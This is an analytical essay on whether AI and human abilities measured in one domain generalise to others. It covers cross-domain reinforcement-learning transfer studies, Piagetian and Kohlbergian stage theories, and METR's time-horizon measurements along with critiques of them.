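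*When Domains Interact* (2026) describes such an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Whichever area they used, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by about 20 percentage points. Science scores also rose after training in other areas, but less readily. Scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless the model had trained on that kind of problem.

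*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar divide. Training in other areas improved performance in mathematics, coding and science, but helped little with logic, simulation and tasks with tables. The paper's explanation is that models' initial training includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything helps bring this knowledge out. Even in mathematics and coding, training in other areas helped mostly on easier benchmarks and much less on harder ones such as AIME.

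These results suggest that training in one area can improve another without the reverse being true. If almost any training raises mathematics scores but only practice in logic raises logic scores, a rise in mathematics scores is poor evidence that a model has also become better at logic. A correlation between the two scores cannot show this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from about 9% to between 21% and 24%, depending on the training data, but made the model worse at coding. Training on mathematics didn't help with puzzles in the experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, perhaps because the puzzles or the models were different. The loss in coding is harder to reconcile with a deep world, where improving one skill shouldn't make another worse.

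*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained on games did poorly at the games but improved by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% on a group of tasks labelled cognition. The researchers took this as strong evidence that training in one area can develop skills that transfer far beyond it.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model played games against itself, and the researchers compared its written reasoning in the games with its reasoning on mathematics problems. Working through cases was about equally common in both (72% and 71%). Calculating expected values, which means weighing each outcome by its probability, was common in games (78%) but much less so in mathematics (28%), where few problems call for it. This suggests that a habit of reasoning carries over when it is useful for the new task. If so, a general score would better predict performance on an untested task if that task rewarded the same habits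 as the tested ones.

In these experiments, skills spread beyond the area of training, but unevenly. How far they spread depends on the area, the difficulty of the tasks and probably the model. Some of the apparent spread may be shallow. A model that has had only its initial training has had little practice at answering questions, so reinforcement learning in any area could help it by teaching it to reason for longer and to state its answer in the expected form. That would raise its scores in many areas without making it better at the subjects being tested.

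The experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base also used a model with only four billion parameters, and carry-over may work differently in much larger ones. A developer could check by training two copies of a large model in the same way, except that one gets no examples from a particular area, and comparing them on new tasks from that area. If the copy without the examples did nearly as well, developers would not need to work on that area separately, and a general score would be good evidence about it.

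## Whether a stage reached in one area holds in others

Developmental psychologists asked how far a child's progress in one skill spreads to others long before anyone asked this about language models. They often describe a child's progress in stages, and a stage seems to describe the whole child. A score of 14 out of 20 describes how a girl did on one test, but if a psychologist reports that she has reached the concrete operational stage, her parents and teachers will probably expect a certain kind of thinking from her in every subject.

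Placing someone at a stage can imply three things that giving them a score does not. The first is that everyone reaches the stages in the same order. The second is that people at a later stage think in a qualitatively different way, not just faster or more accurately. The third is that one way of thinking governs how a person handles very different kinds of content.

Only the single-structure claim justifies drawing a conclusion about the whole person from a test in one area. Piano grades, for example, come in a fixed order, and the later ones require kinds of playing that beginners don't do at all, but a pianist who has passed grade 8 may be unable to play the violin.

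### Piaget's conservation tasks

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided the development of thinking into four main stages. He tested for the third, concrete operations, with conservation tasks. In the best-known task, a child agrees that two identical glasses hold the same amount of water. The experimenter pours the water from one glass into a taller, narrower one and asks whether the amounts are still the same. Younger children usually say that the taller glass has more. From about the age of seven, most children say the amounts are equal and can explain why. They may say that nobody added any water, that you could pour it back, or that the new glass is taller but also thinner.

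Piaget thought these explanations revealed a new system of mental operations, which are actions that a child can carry out and reverse in thought. He thought children used the same system to reason about water, sort objects into classes, and arrange sticks in order of length.

Piaget's own results complicated the idea that a stage reached in one area holds in others. An experimenter can roll a ball of clay into a sausage and ask whether it still has the same amount of clay, the same weight and the same volume. Children in his studies typically understood at about seven or eight that the amount stays the same, at nine or ten that the weight does, and at eleven or twelve that the volume does. An eight-year-old might insist that the sausage has just as much clay as before, because nobody took any away, and then say that it's lighter because it's thinner. Piaget called this horizontal décalage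 (from the French for a gap or time lag), which means mastering a form of reasoning on one kind of content before applying it to another.

Horizontal décalage is mostly consistent with the claim that stages come in a fixed order, since children still fail each task before they pass it and usually master amount, then weight, then volume. It is much harder to reconcile with the claim that one system of operations governs all of a child's thinking. If that were true, a child who argues that the amount is the same because nobody took any away should apply the same argument to weight at the same age. A tester who asked only about amount would call an eight-year-old concrete operational, but the child might not reason that way about volume for another three or four years.

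Piaget suggested that the new operations are harder to apply to some kinds of content than to others. That may be true, but a psychologist who can't predict which kinds will be harder, and for how long, still has to test each one separately.

### How Kohlberg scored moral reasoning

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, began applying Piaget's approach to moral reasoning in the 1950s. His interview consists of invented dilemmas. In one, a man called Heinz can't afford the only drug that might save his dying wife, and the interviewer asks whether he should steal it. In another, a father wants the money that his son Joe has earned and saved.

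A person's stage depends on their reasons, so two people who disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug can be at the same stage. Someone at stage 1 might say that Heinz would go to prison. Someone at stage 3 might say that a good husband looks after his wife, and someone at stage 4 might say that society would fall apart if people broke the law whenever it suited them. Kohlberg described six stages, but his scoring manual covers only five.

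To score an interview, a rater picks out the judgments a person made and the reasons for them, looks for matching examples in Kohlberg's manual, and combines the matches into an overall stage. In a 2001 article in the Jean Piaget Society's *Genetic Epistemologist*, Theo Dawson counts 219 such examples for the Heinz and Joe dilemmas. Kohlberg and his colleagues built the manual from seven sets of interviews in a long-running study of boys, each covering six rounds of questions at four-year intervals. They had revised their definitions of the stages as earlier rounds came in. The boys' progress through the stages therefore partly reflects how well Kohlberg had fitted the stages to boys like them, so evidence from other people is stronger.

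Most of that evidence supports the claim of order. According to *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, studies in more than 30 societies found that people move through the stages in the same sequence, though they stop at different points. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort statements, each typical of one stage, by moral sophistication. The students' ranking matched Kohlberg's. This shows that people recognise later stages as more sophisticated, but it does not directly show that each person passes through them in turn.

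Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, found no clear evidence of a specific order of stages among 234 people who took the Defining Issues Test, a multiple-choice alternative to Kohlberg's interview. They repeated a 1978 study with a more representative group of adults and did not reproduce its results. A preference for certain answers may develop differently from the ability to give reasons in an interview, so any conflict with interview results could come from the test.

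### How consistent people were within the interview

The main evidence for a single structure is that 67% of people's judgments in Kohlberg's interview fell at one stage, and 99% fell at that stage or an adjacent one. If people reasoned in unrelated ways about life, law and promises, their judgments should have been spread across more stages.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because 52% of pairings would count as "same or adjacent" by chance. A five-stage scale allows 25 pairings of one judgment with another, and 13 of them meet that standard: five at the same stage and eight at adjacent stages.

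Even 52% is too low if some stages are much more common than others. Suppose that 45% of all judgments in a group of adults are at stage 3, 45% are at stage 4, and 5% each are at stages 2 and 5. Suppose also that nobody has a stage, and each person's judgments are 20 random draws from this mixture. About 95% of a person's judgments would still fall at their most common stage or an adjacent one, and a little over half at the most common stage itself. In such a group, 67% would be moderate evidence of consistency, and 99% would be almost no evidence. The chance figures would be lower in a sample that included young children, because the judgments would cover more of the scale.

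The scoring rules also raise the apparent consistency. When someone gives a lower-stage reason and then a higher-stage version of the same idea, the rater discards the lower one. Kohlberg justified this by his view that each stage absorbs the one before it, so the higher answer already includes the lower. But because this rule comes from the theory and reduces the variation raters find, the resulting consistency isn't independent support for the theory.

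### Krebs's studies and the defence from competence

All of these judgments came from one interview about similar dilemmas faced by fictional people. In 1991, Dennis Krebs and his co-authors tested a wider range by giving 60 adults four dilemmas and scoring their reasoning by stage. The adults scored highest on Kohlberg's material and lowest on a dilemma about drink-driving. A person's score on Kohlberg's test would therefore tend to overstate the stage of their reasoning about whether to drive home from a party after drinking.

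The averages could differ in this way even if the adults ranked in the same order for their reasoning about Heinz and about drink-driving. Kohlberg's interview might then still be a good way to compare people, but it would be a poor way to find out what stage of reasoning someone uses outside the interview, which is what a stage label is supposed to show.

Kohlberg replied that competence differs from performance. His interview measures competence, the highest stage at which a person can reason, because the stories are simple, nobody in the room has anything to gain from the answer, and the interviewer keeps asking for reasons. Someone who has been drinking and wants to get home may reason at a lower stage without having lost the ability to reason at a higher one.

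This reply makes the interview less informative, because a test of competence supports a claim about what someone can do, whereas most people who want to know a person's moral stage want to know what he or she will usually do. The reply also risks making the theory impossible to refute, because a supporter can attribute any low score outside the interview to performance. To avoid that, the supporter has to predict which conditions lower people's reasoning and then show that it recovers when those conditions are absent. For drink-driving, an interviewer could question sober people about it as patiently as Kohlberg's interviewers asked about Heinz. If they still reasoned at a lower stage, their competence itself would vary with the topic.

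The psychologist Lawrence Walker reviewed the research and concluded that people are more consistent than Krebs thought. They disagree partly because they differ in how strictly they define consistency. A person who reasons at stage 4 about Heinz and stage 3 about drink-driving is consistent by the "same or adjacent" standard. But according to the theory, stages 3 and 4 are different ways of thinking, and moving from one to the other takes years.

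In 2005 Krebs and Kathy Denton proposed replacing Kohlberg's model with a more pragmatic one. They argued that people keep their earlier ways of reasoning as they acquire new ones, and use whichever suits the situation and their own purposes. In *An Evolutionary Reconceptualization of Kohlberg's Model of Moral Development* (2005), Krebs describes his group's research and concludes that Kohlberg's model is poorly equipped to explain the moral judgments people make in everyday life. Defenders of the older approach thought a replacement was premature, partly because of evidence that moral stages are related to social behaviour. Such a relationship is useful for prediction, but it could exist even if each person reasoned at several stages.

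In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999), Rest, Narvaez and colleagues keep much of Kohlberg's theory but think it is useful mainly for macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and the structure of society, including fairness to strangers. They distinguish this from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with every day, such as by remembering a friend's birthday. If they are right, "stage of moral reasoning" is too broad a name for what Kohlberg's interview measures.

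They also give up the idea that people move through the stages one at a time. They cite the psychologist Robert Siegler, who described development as a series of overlapping waves. At any age a child has several ways of thinking about a problem, and the more advanced ones gradually become more frequent. On this account, someone might give 20% of her reasons at stage 2, 50% at stage 3 and 30% at stage 4. Stage 3 would be her most common stage, but a prediction that her next reason will be at stage 3 would be wrong half the time.

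The form of the test also affects which stage a person appears to reach. In Kohlberg's interview, people have to produce their own arguments, and they rarely score at the highest stages. In the Defining Issues Test, which Rest helped to develop, people rate and rank arguments written by someone else, and highest-stage thinking appears more often. Rest and colleagues compare the difference to recalling an old telephone number and picking it out of a list. They add that people often can't explain how they reached a judgment, so the interview may miss reasoning that they use but can't put into words. If so, even Kohlberg's claim to measure the highest stage a person can reach is doubtful, because the result depends on whether the person has to produce an argument or only recognise one.

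### Later theories of stages

Most later theorists kept ordered levels but stopped assigning one level to the whole person. In his 1980 skill theory, the American psychologist Kurt Fischer assigned levels to particular skills, such as understanding that someone can be nice and mean at the same time. Each skill develops with practice, so a child can be at different levels in different skills.

Fischer also found that the level of a single skill changes with support. In his group's experiments, an adult acted out a story with dolls and a child then acted out a similar one. When the same child made up a story without a demonstration, even a few minutes later, it was typically simpler. Fischer therefore described a range for each skill, from the functional level a child reaches alone to the optimal level the child reaches with good support. Kohlberg's competence and performance would be two points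 in such a range. AI systems raise a similar difficulty, since their scores depend on how they are elicited.

Michael Commons's Model of Hierarchical Complexity assigns stages to tasks. It has 15 levels, called orders, and a performance is at a given order if it completes a task of that order. Dawson lists three conditions for an action to be at a higher order than others. It must be defined in terms of the lower-order actions, organise them, and do so in a way that isn't arbitrary and that the lower-order actions could not achieve alone.

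In arithmetic, for example, a child who can add and multiply can work out 4 + 1 and 3 × 5. To work out 3 × (4 + 1), the child also has to coordinate the two operations and do them in the right sequence. A child who can solve both simpler problems may still fail at this one, so the combined task is of a higher order.

This definition makes the claims of order and qualitative change clearer than they were in Piaget's theory, because the higher task contains the lower ones and adds something they lack. It does not assume a single structure. The order of 3 × (4 + 1) is a property of that task, and a child who can do it may or may not manage tasks of the same order about friendship or floating objects. Saying that someone "is at" an order summarises their performance on many tasks, and the summary covers only the range of tasks they were given.

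Robbie Case, a Canadian psychologist, took a position between Piaget's and Fischer's. He thought children develop a few central conceptual structures, each covering a wide area such as number, space or stories about people's intentions. A child who grasps the mental number line can use it to count money, tell the time and predict which way a balance will tip. Case and his colleagues taught the number line to children who lacked it, and the children improved at quantity tasks they had not practised. But a better understanding of number would not by itself improve a child's understanding of stories. The areas still tend to advance together, and Case attributed this to working memory, which grows with age and limits how complex each structure can be.

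David Henry Feldman gave standard developmental tests to a few child prodigies in chess and musical composition, and their results were close to normal for their age. These cases show that a child can reach a very advanced level in one field without a matching advance in general reasoning. A handful of prodigies can't show how often this happens, and chess and music may be unusual in how much a young child can achieve through talent and practice in that field alone.

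In 2004 Feldman also suggested a way to keep Piaget's stages by dividing each one into two halves. In the first half, a child builds the new system of thinking, and in the second, the child extends it to more and more kinds of content. Horizontal décalage is then a normal part of a stage instead of an exception to it. But a child who has only just built the system will not yet apply it widely, so a tester would have to know how far through the stage the child is before drawing any conclusion about untested content.

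### Dawson's comparison of scoring systems

If each area has its own stages, it is hard to compare a person's levels across areas, because stage 3 in one system might be easier to reach than stage 3 in another. Dawson likens this to having a separate ruler for every area and no way to compare the rulers. Her studies tested whether a general system based on Commons's model, which scores answers without matching them to samples in a manual, gives the same results as systems made for one area.

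In the 2001 study, eight expert raters scored up to 42 passages from interviews on a range of subjects and explained their reasoning aloud. Six used the general system. The other two had trained in Kohlberg's system for scoring moral judgment and in the psychologist Cheryl Armon's related system for scoring ideas about the good life.

One passage came from a person who thought education would make life richer because "your mind would be open to a lot more things". All eight raters put the passage at the same level. One of the Kohlberg-trained raters considered what the person meant by a richer life and an open mind. A rater using the general system pointed out that the passage connects two abstract ideas in a simple logical relation: education opens the mind, and an open mind makes life richer.

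Scores from the two groups agreed within one full order 97.6% of the time. This is a loose standard, like "same or adjacent" on Kohlberg's scale. The general system's raters used an 11-point scale, with two points to each order. Two raters choosing points at random would agree within one order about 40% of the time (49 of 121 possible pairings). The groups agreed within half an order 71.4% of the time, compared with a chance rate of about 26%. The six raters who shared a system agreed only slightly more often, 78.5% of the time. The two systems gave similar but not identical results, with the general system scoring about half an order higher.

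The study shows that different measures give similar results for the same passage. Nobody compared two sets of passages from the same person, so the study doesn't show whether someone who reasons at one level about education will reason at the same level about physics.

An earlier comparison by Dawson came closer to testing that. It used three interviews, on moral dilemmas, good education and the good life, and scored each with a different system. After correction for measurement error, the correlations between the stage scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.97; the uncorrected correlations were lower. All three interviews asked people to talk about values, and a person who explains moral judgments clearly will probably also explain clearly what makes a good life.

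Age can inflate such correlations, just as release dates inflate correlations between AI benchmarks. Another of Dawson's studies found a correlation of 0.92 between Kohlberg's system and the general one on 378 moral interviews, but the participants ranged in age from 5 to 86.

In 637 moral interviews, the two systems agreed within half an order 84 to 89% of the time at the higher orders but only 50 to 61% at the lower ones. Dawson and her co-author thought Kohlberg's definitions were at fault. The youngest boys in his original study were ten, and by that age many children have already begun to use abstract ideas, so he had little good evidence about how younger children reason. A stage system can therefore describe adults reasonably well but children poorly, even within the area it was made for.

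### A global dimension in early childhood

The strongest evidence here for something general comes from a study of how fast children improve, Rhemtulla and Tucker-Drob's *Correlated longitudinal changes across linguistic, achievement, and psychomotor domains in early childhood* (2011). It used data from a representative sample of American children born in 2001 (8,950 children according to the abstract, 10,200 according to the method section). The children took tests of mathematics, reading, spoken language, gross motor skills (such as hopping and catching) and fine motor skills (such as copying shapes) up to three times, at average ages of about four and a half, five and a half, and six.

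Most research on general ability compares people's scores at one point in time. Rhemtulla and Tucker-Drob instead estimated how fast each child improved in each area and asked whether children who improved quickly in one also improved quickly in the others. All ten correlations were positive. The highest was 0.62, between mathematics and reading. The lowest, 0.11 between spoken language and fine motor skills, was too small to distinguish from zero.

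A single factor accounted for an average of 42% of the differences in children's rates of change. The average hides large differences between the areas:

| Area | Share of differences in rate of change due to the common factor |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74% |
| Fine motor skills | 61% |
| Reading | 32% |
| Gross motor skills | 32% |
| Spoken language | 8% |

(The shares are the squares of the loadings that Rhemtulla and Tucker-Drob report.) A child's progress in mathematics is therefore fairly good evidence about the common factor, but we can infer almost nothing from that factor about progress in spoken language. The low share for spoken language may partly reflect the test, in which children retold two stories and were scored from 0 to 5.

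Home background doesn't seem to explain why children's progress in different areas is linked. When Rhemtulla and Tucker-Drob controlled for age, family income and education, health, breastfeeding and number of siblings, the common factor's share of the variation fell from 58% to 31% for children's starting levels, but only from 44% to 42% for their rates of change. Something else, such as attention, working memory, genes or good teaching, may affect progress in several areas. The estimates depend heavily on two measurements per child, because only 1,850 children took the tests a third time.

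These findings count against the idea that every skill develops on its own, but they don't establish that a child is at the same stage in every area. Suppose three children come to understand that reshaping clay doesn't change its amount at the ages of six, seven and eight, and each understands two years later that it doesn't change its weight either. Their ages on the two tasks correlate perfectly because the gap is the same for every child. Yet each child spends two years giving the more advanced answer about amount and the less advanced answer about weight. Even a perfect general dimension is therefore compatible with horizontal décalage. It helps a psychologist predict which child will master a task first, but not which tasks a particular child can do now.

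### Risk levels for AI models

AI developers also assign capability levels to their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, sets a separate threshold for the level "High" in each area. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026. Because each area has its own threshold, this gap does not by itself show that the models' abilities in cybersecurity were about seven months behind their abilities in biology.

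The labels don't support that conclusion, because nobody has calibrated the levels in the two areas to each other. In biology, High roughly means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, it roughly means that a model could remove an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. If OpenAI had set the cybersecurity threshold lower, a model might have reached it before the biology threshold.

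OpenAI also applied both labels as a precaution. It decided twice that stronger safeguards were necessary, for different models and on different evidence. The levels within each area are ordered, but OpenAI doesn't claim in the framework that a single structure underlies them. A High rating in one area therefore doesn't replace testing the model in another.

### What would show that a stage generalises

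The most direct test would be to give the same people tasks with very different content and check whether they reach the same level on all of them. They might explain a moral dilemma, work out why some objects float, and interpret a quarrel between friends. The researchers would have to define the levels in advance and use the same definition for all three tasks. A different rater should score each task without seeing the person's other answers, because a rater who has just read an impressive moral argument may be generous about the physics. People should also get the same amount of help on every task, since Fischer's work suggests that demonstrating only one of them could create a difference in level.

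The researchers should then count exact matches and compare their rate with the rate expected by chance and the rate for two tasks with similar content. In the invented group of adults described earlier, with 45% of judgments at each of two stages and 5% at each of two others, two unrelated judgments would match exactly about 41% of the time. The rate for similar tasks shows how much the scores vary even when the subject stays the same.

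Suppose two moral dilemmas place a person at the same level 75% of the time. If a moral dilemma and a physics problem agree 73% of the time, the change of subject has made almost no difference, and one interview would be good evidence of a person's level in both areas. If they agree only 45% of the time, a person's level on one is almost no evidence of their level on the other. The people tested should be of similar age, since a wide range of ages would inflate the agreement.

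Testing the same people repeatedly would provide stronger evidence. If a single structure governs reasoning in all three areas, a person who reaches a new level in one should reach it in the others at about the same time, even in areas where they have had no special teaching. If the changes come years apart, as they do for the amount, weight and volume of clay, each area needs its own test.

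## Whether a trend measured on software tasks holds for other work

In the clay example, a psychologist who knew about the two-year gap could predict when each child would master weight. People who follow AI hope to make similar predictions. If abilities in different fields improve at the same pace, a trend in one field is evidence of how fast the others are improving, though not of how good models already are in those fields.

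The trend people most often apply beyond software comes from METR's time horizons, which METR measures mainly on software tasks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart of these time horizons for signs that the whole AI boom is speeding up or tapering off.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure to express AI capabilities in human terms. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the results and explains the current procedure. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can grade the answers. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the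 geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates or the time its own quality checks took.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length for people, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by e^β. The average slope on METR's original tasks was about 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. With that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon should complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is about 24 minutes.

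When agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

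### Where the software tasks run out

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results that METR published, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
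| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR has since corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so the exact values are out of date. Changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the yearly growth in horizons from nearly fivefold to sevenfold. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Even within software, the measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks the evaluators choose.

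To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. It has few tasks long enough that the newest models usually fail them. The enlarged set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In April 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

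In November 2026, METR published new results that add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), describe the results as evidence that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

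### Time horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared the trend on its own tasks with trends on other benchmarks and in self-driving. METR used published scores rather than running the models again, so it looked for benchmarks with scores for many models and some information about how long people take on the questions.

If a benchmark reported separate scores for questions of different difficulty, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. If it reported only a total score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that total. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. A model with a one-hour horizon should complete about 77%, 50% and 23% of them, for a total of 50%. A total of 62% would imply a two-hour horizon, and 73% a four-hour horizon.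 If the true slope is not 0.6, these estimates can be badly wrong, especially when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task.

The human times were often rough too. A METR researcher timed himself on one set of competition mathematics problems. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, he assumed typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews.

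For self-driving, METR used reports of how far Tesla cars travelled before the driver had to take over, and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. The 50% horizon is the length of drive for which there is an even chance that the driver won't have to take over. Drivers may have used the system mainly in conditions they knew it could handle. METR also thought that Waymo, a competitor, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

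The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and programs through their screens, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

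The growth rates were therefore much more alike than the levels, at least outside self-driving. At four months per doubling, a 50-fold gap is a delay of a little under two years, which is about how far METR found computer use behind the other fields. Someone who judged computer use from the software results alone would have greatly overestimated what models could do, but would have had a fair idea of how fast they were improving.

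Even a fair estimate of the growth rate is a poor basis for predicting the current level. The computer-use figures date from March 2025, when the time horizon was about two minutes. By November 2026, it would have been about 20 minutes if it had doubled every six months, or about 34 hours if it had doubled every two months. Both rates are within the range METR found for software, mathematics and science, so finding the current level requires a new measurement.

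The comparison also covers few kinds of work. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of both. Benchmark creators may favour fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster and more uniform than it is. Self-driving, the only domain in the comparison that didn't come from a benchmark, had the slowest growth.

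### When task length stops measuring difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That is true of METR's software tasks as a whole, but it has to be checked in each new domain, and in some domains it is not true.

The length of a video is a poor measure of how hard it is to answer questions about it. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this slow decline continued, the model would drop to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Crediting it with a horizon of more than 16 hours would be absurd, since it got about a third of the questions wrong on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

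Long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material, so METR also ran a small model, GPT-4o mini, on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of the video is needed to answer each question. The length of the relevant parts made almost no difference either. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps. For example, a question about three moments in a film is about equally complicated whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours.

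The horizon is a poor measure when success depends only weakly on task length, because a small change in the success rate then changes the horizon a lot. Suppose a model completes half of all one-hour tasks, so that its horizon is one hour, and its success rate on those tasks then rises to 60%. With a slope of 0.6 in the formula, the horizon rises to about 1.6 hours. With a slope of 0.1, the same improvement raises it to about 17 hours. METR therefore left out benchmarks on which more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25.

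The measure's failure on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is more surprising because those jobs seem close to METR's own tasks. You would expect clients to pay more for jobs that take longer, but a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote in a post for METR that he still doesn't know why. A measure can therefore fail even on work that looks nearly the same as the work where it succeeded.

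Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty even on METR's own tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human completion time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth in time horizon between GPT-4 in March 2023 (about 4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (about 40 minutes) was within the 2-to-30-minute range.

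### The dispute over the software trend

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, focuses on how few tasks were used to measure that year's progress. The best models' horizons were then between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks were in that range. The critique gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, of which there were apparently only six. Its horizon of 59 minutes depended heavily on those six.

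The task descriptions were also public. Most of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers had commercial reasons to train on anyway. If developers trained heavily on this kind of work, the trend could be real for the tasks METR chose but poorly predict progress on work that developers had neglected.

The critique's other argument is that the exponential trend comes partly from the mathematics of converting scores into horizons. One can reproduce the trend from each model's total score and the lengths of the tasks, without knowing which tasks the model completed. In the three-length benchmark described earlier, steady gains in the score, from 50% to 62% to 73%, doubled the horizon each time, from one hour to two to four.

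A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves produce the same trend. The employee attributed the trend to the task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores on them rising at a fairly steady rate. This answers the objection that the logistic curve creates the trend, but confirms that the choice of scale matters. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each additional degree means the same increase in heat. If he is right, the finding that horizons grow exponentially does not establish that general capability grows exponentially.

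Kwa accepts many of the criticisms, including that tasks a computer can grade tend to overstate performance on real work because developers can train on them. He also warns against reading much into small differences. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Kwa still defends the long-run growth rate on software and research tasks, one doubling every six or seven months. Large errors in single horizons have little effect on this rate. Growth from one second to one hour is about 12 doublings, so if the final horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the true number is 11 or 13. Claims about a recent change of pace are much less secure, because growth from one hour to four is only two doublings, and the same error could make it one or three. He also reports a colleague's related concern that most of the longer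 tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### Real research at AI companies

Even the defensible claim is about tasks that differ from most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He cites differences that METR itself had listed, including that the tasks never require an agent to work with anyone else and that few penalize a single mistake. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test.

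Data from inside AI companies now allow a more direct comparison. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's figures on how often their agents succeed at their staff's tasks. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

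Naam puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He compares the companies' figures with the horizons METR's trend would predict from their models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index, about nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google. No one measured those horizons. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the 4 hours for Mythos, though Mythos was an older model by the time OpenAI collected its latest data.

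Part of the gap may come from how people count time. METR's professionals start each task with no knowledge of the project, and someone who knows it well might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own researchers would need, a four-hour METR task could correspond to as little as 24 minutes of their work. That adjustment would remove most of the difference from Mythos, but Naam's nine-hour prediction, adjusted the same way, would still be about three times the 16 minutes.

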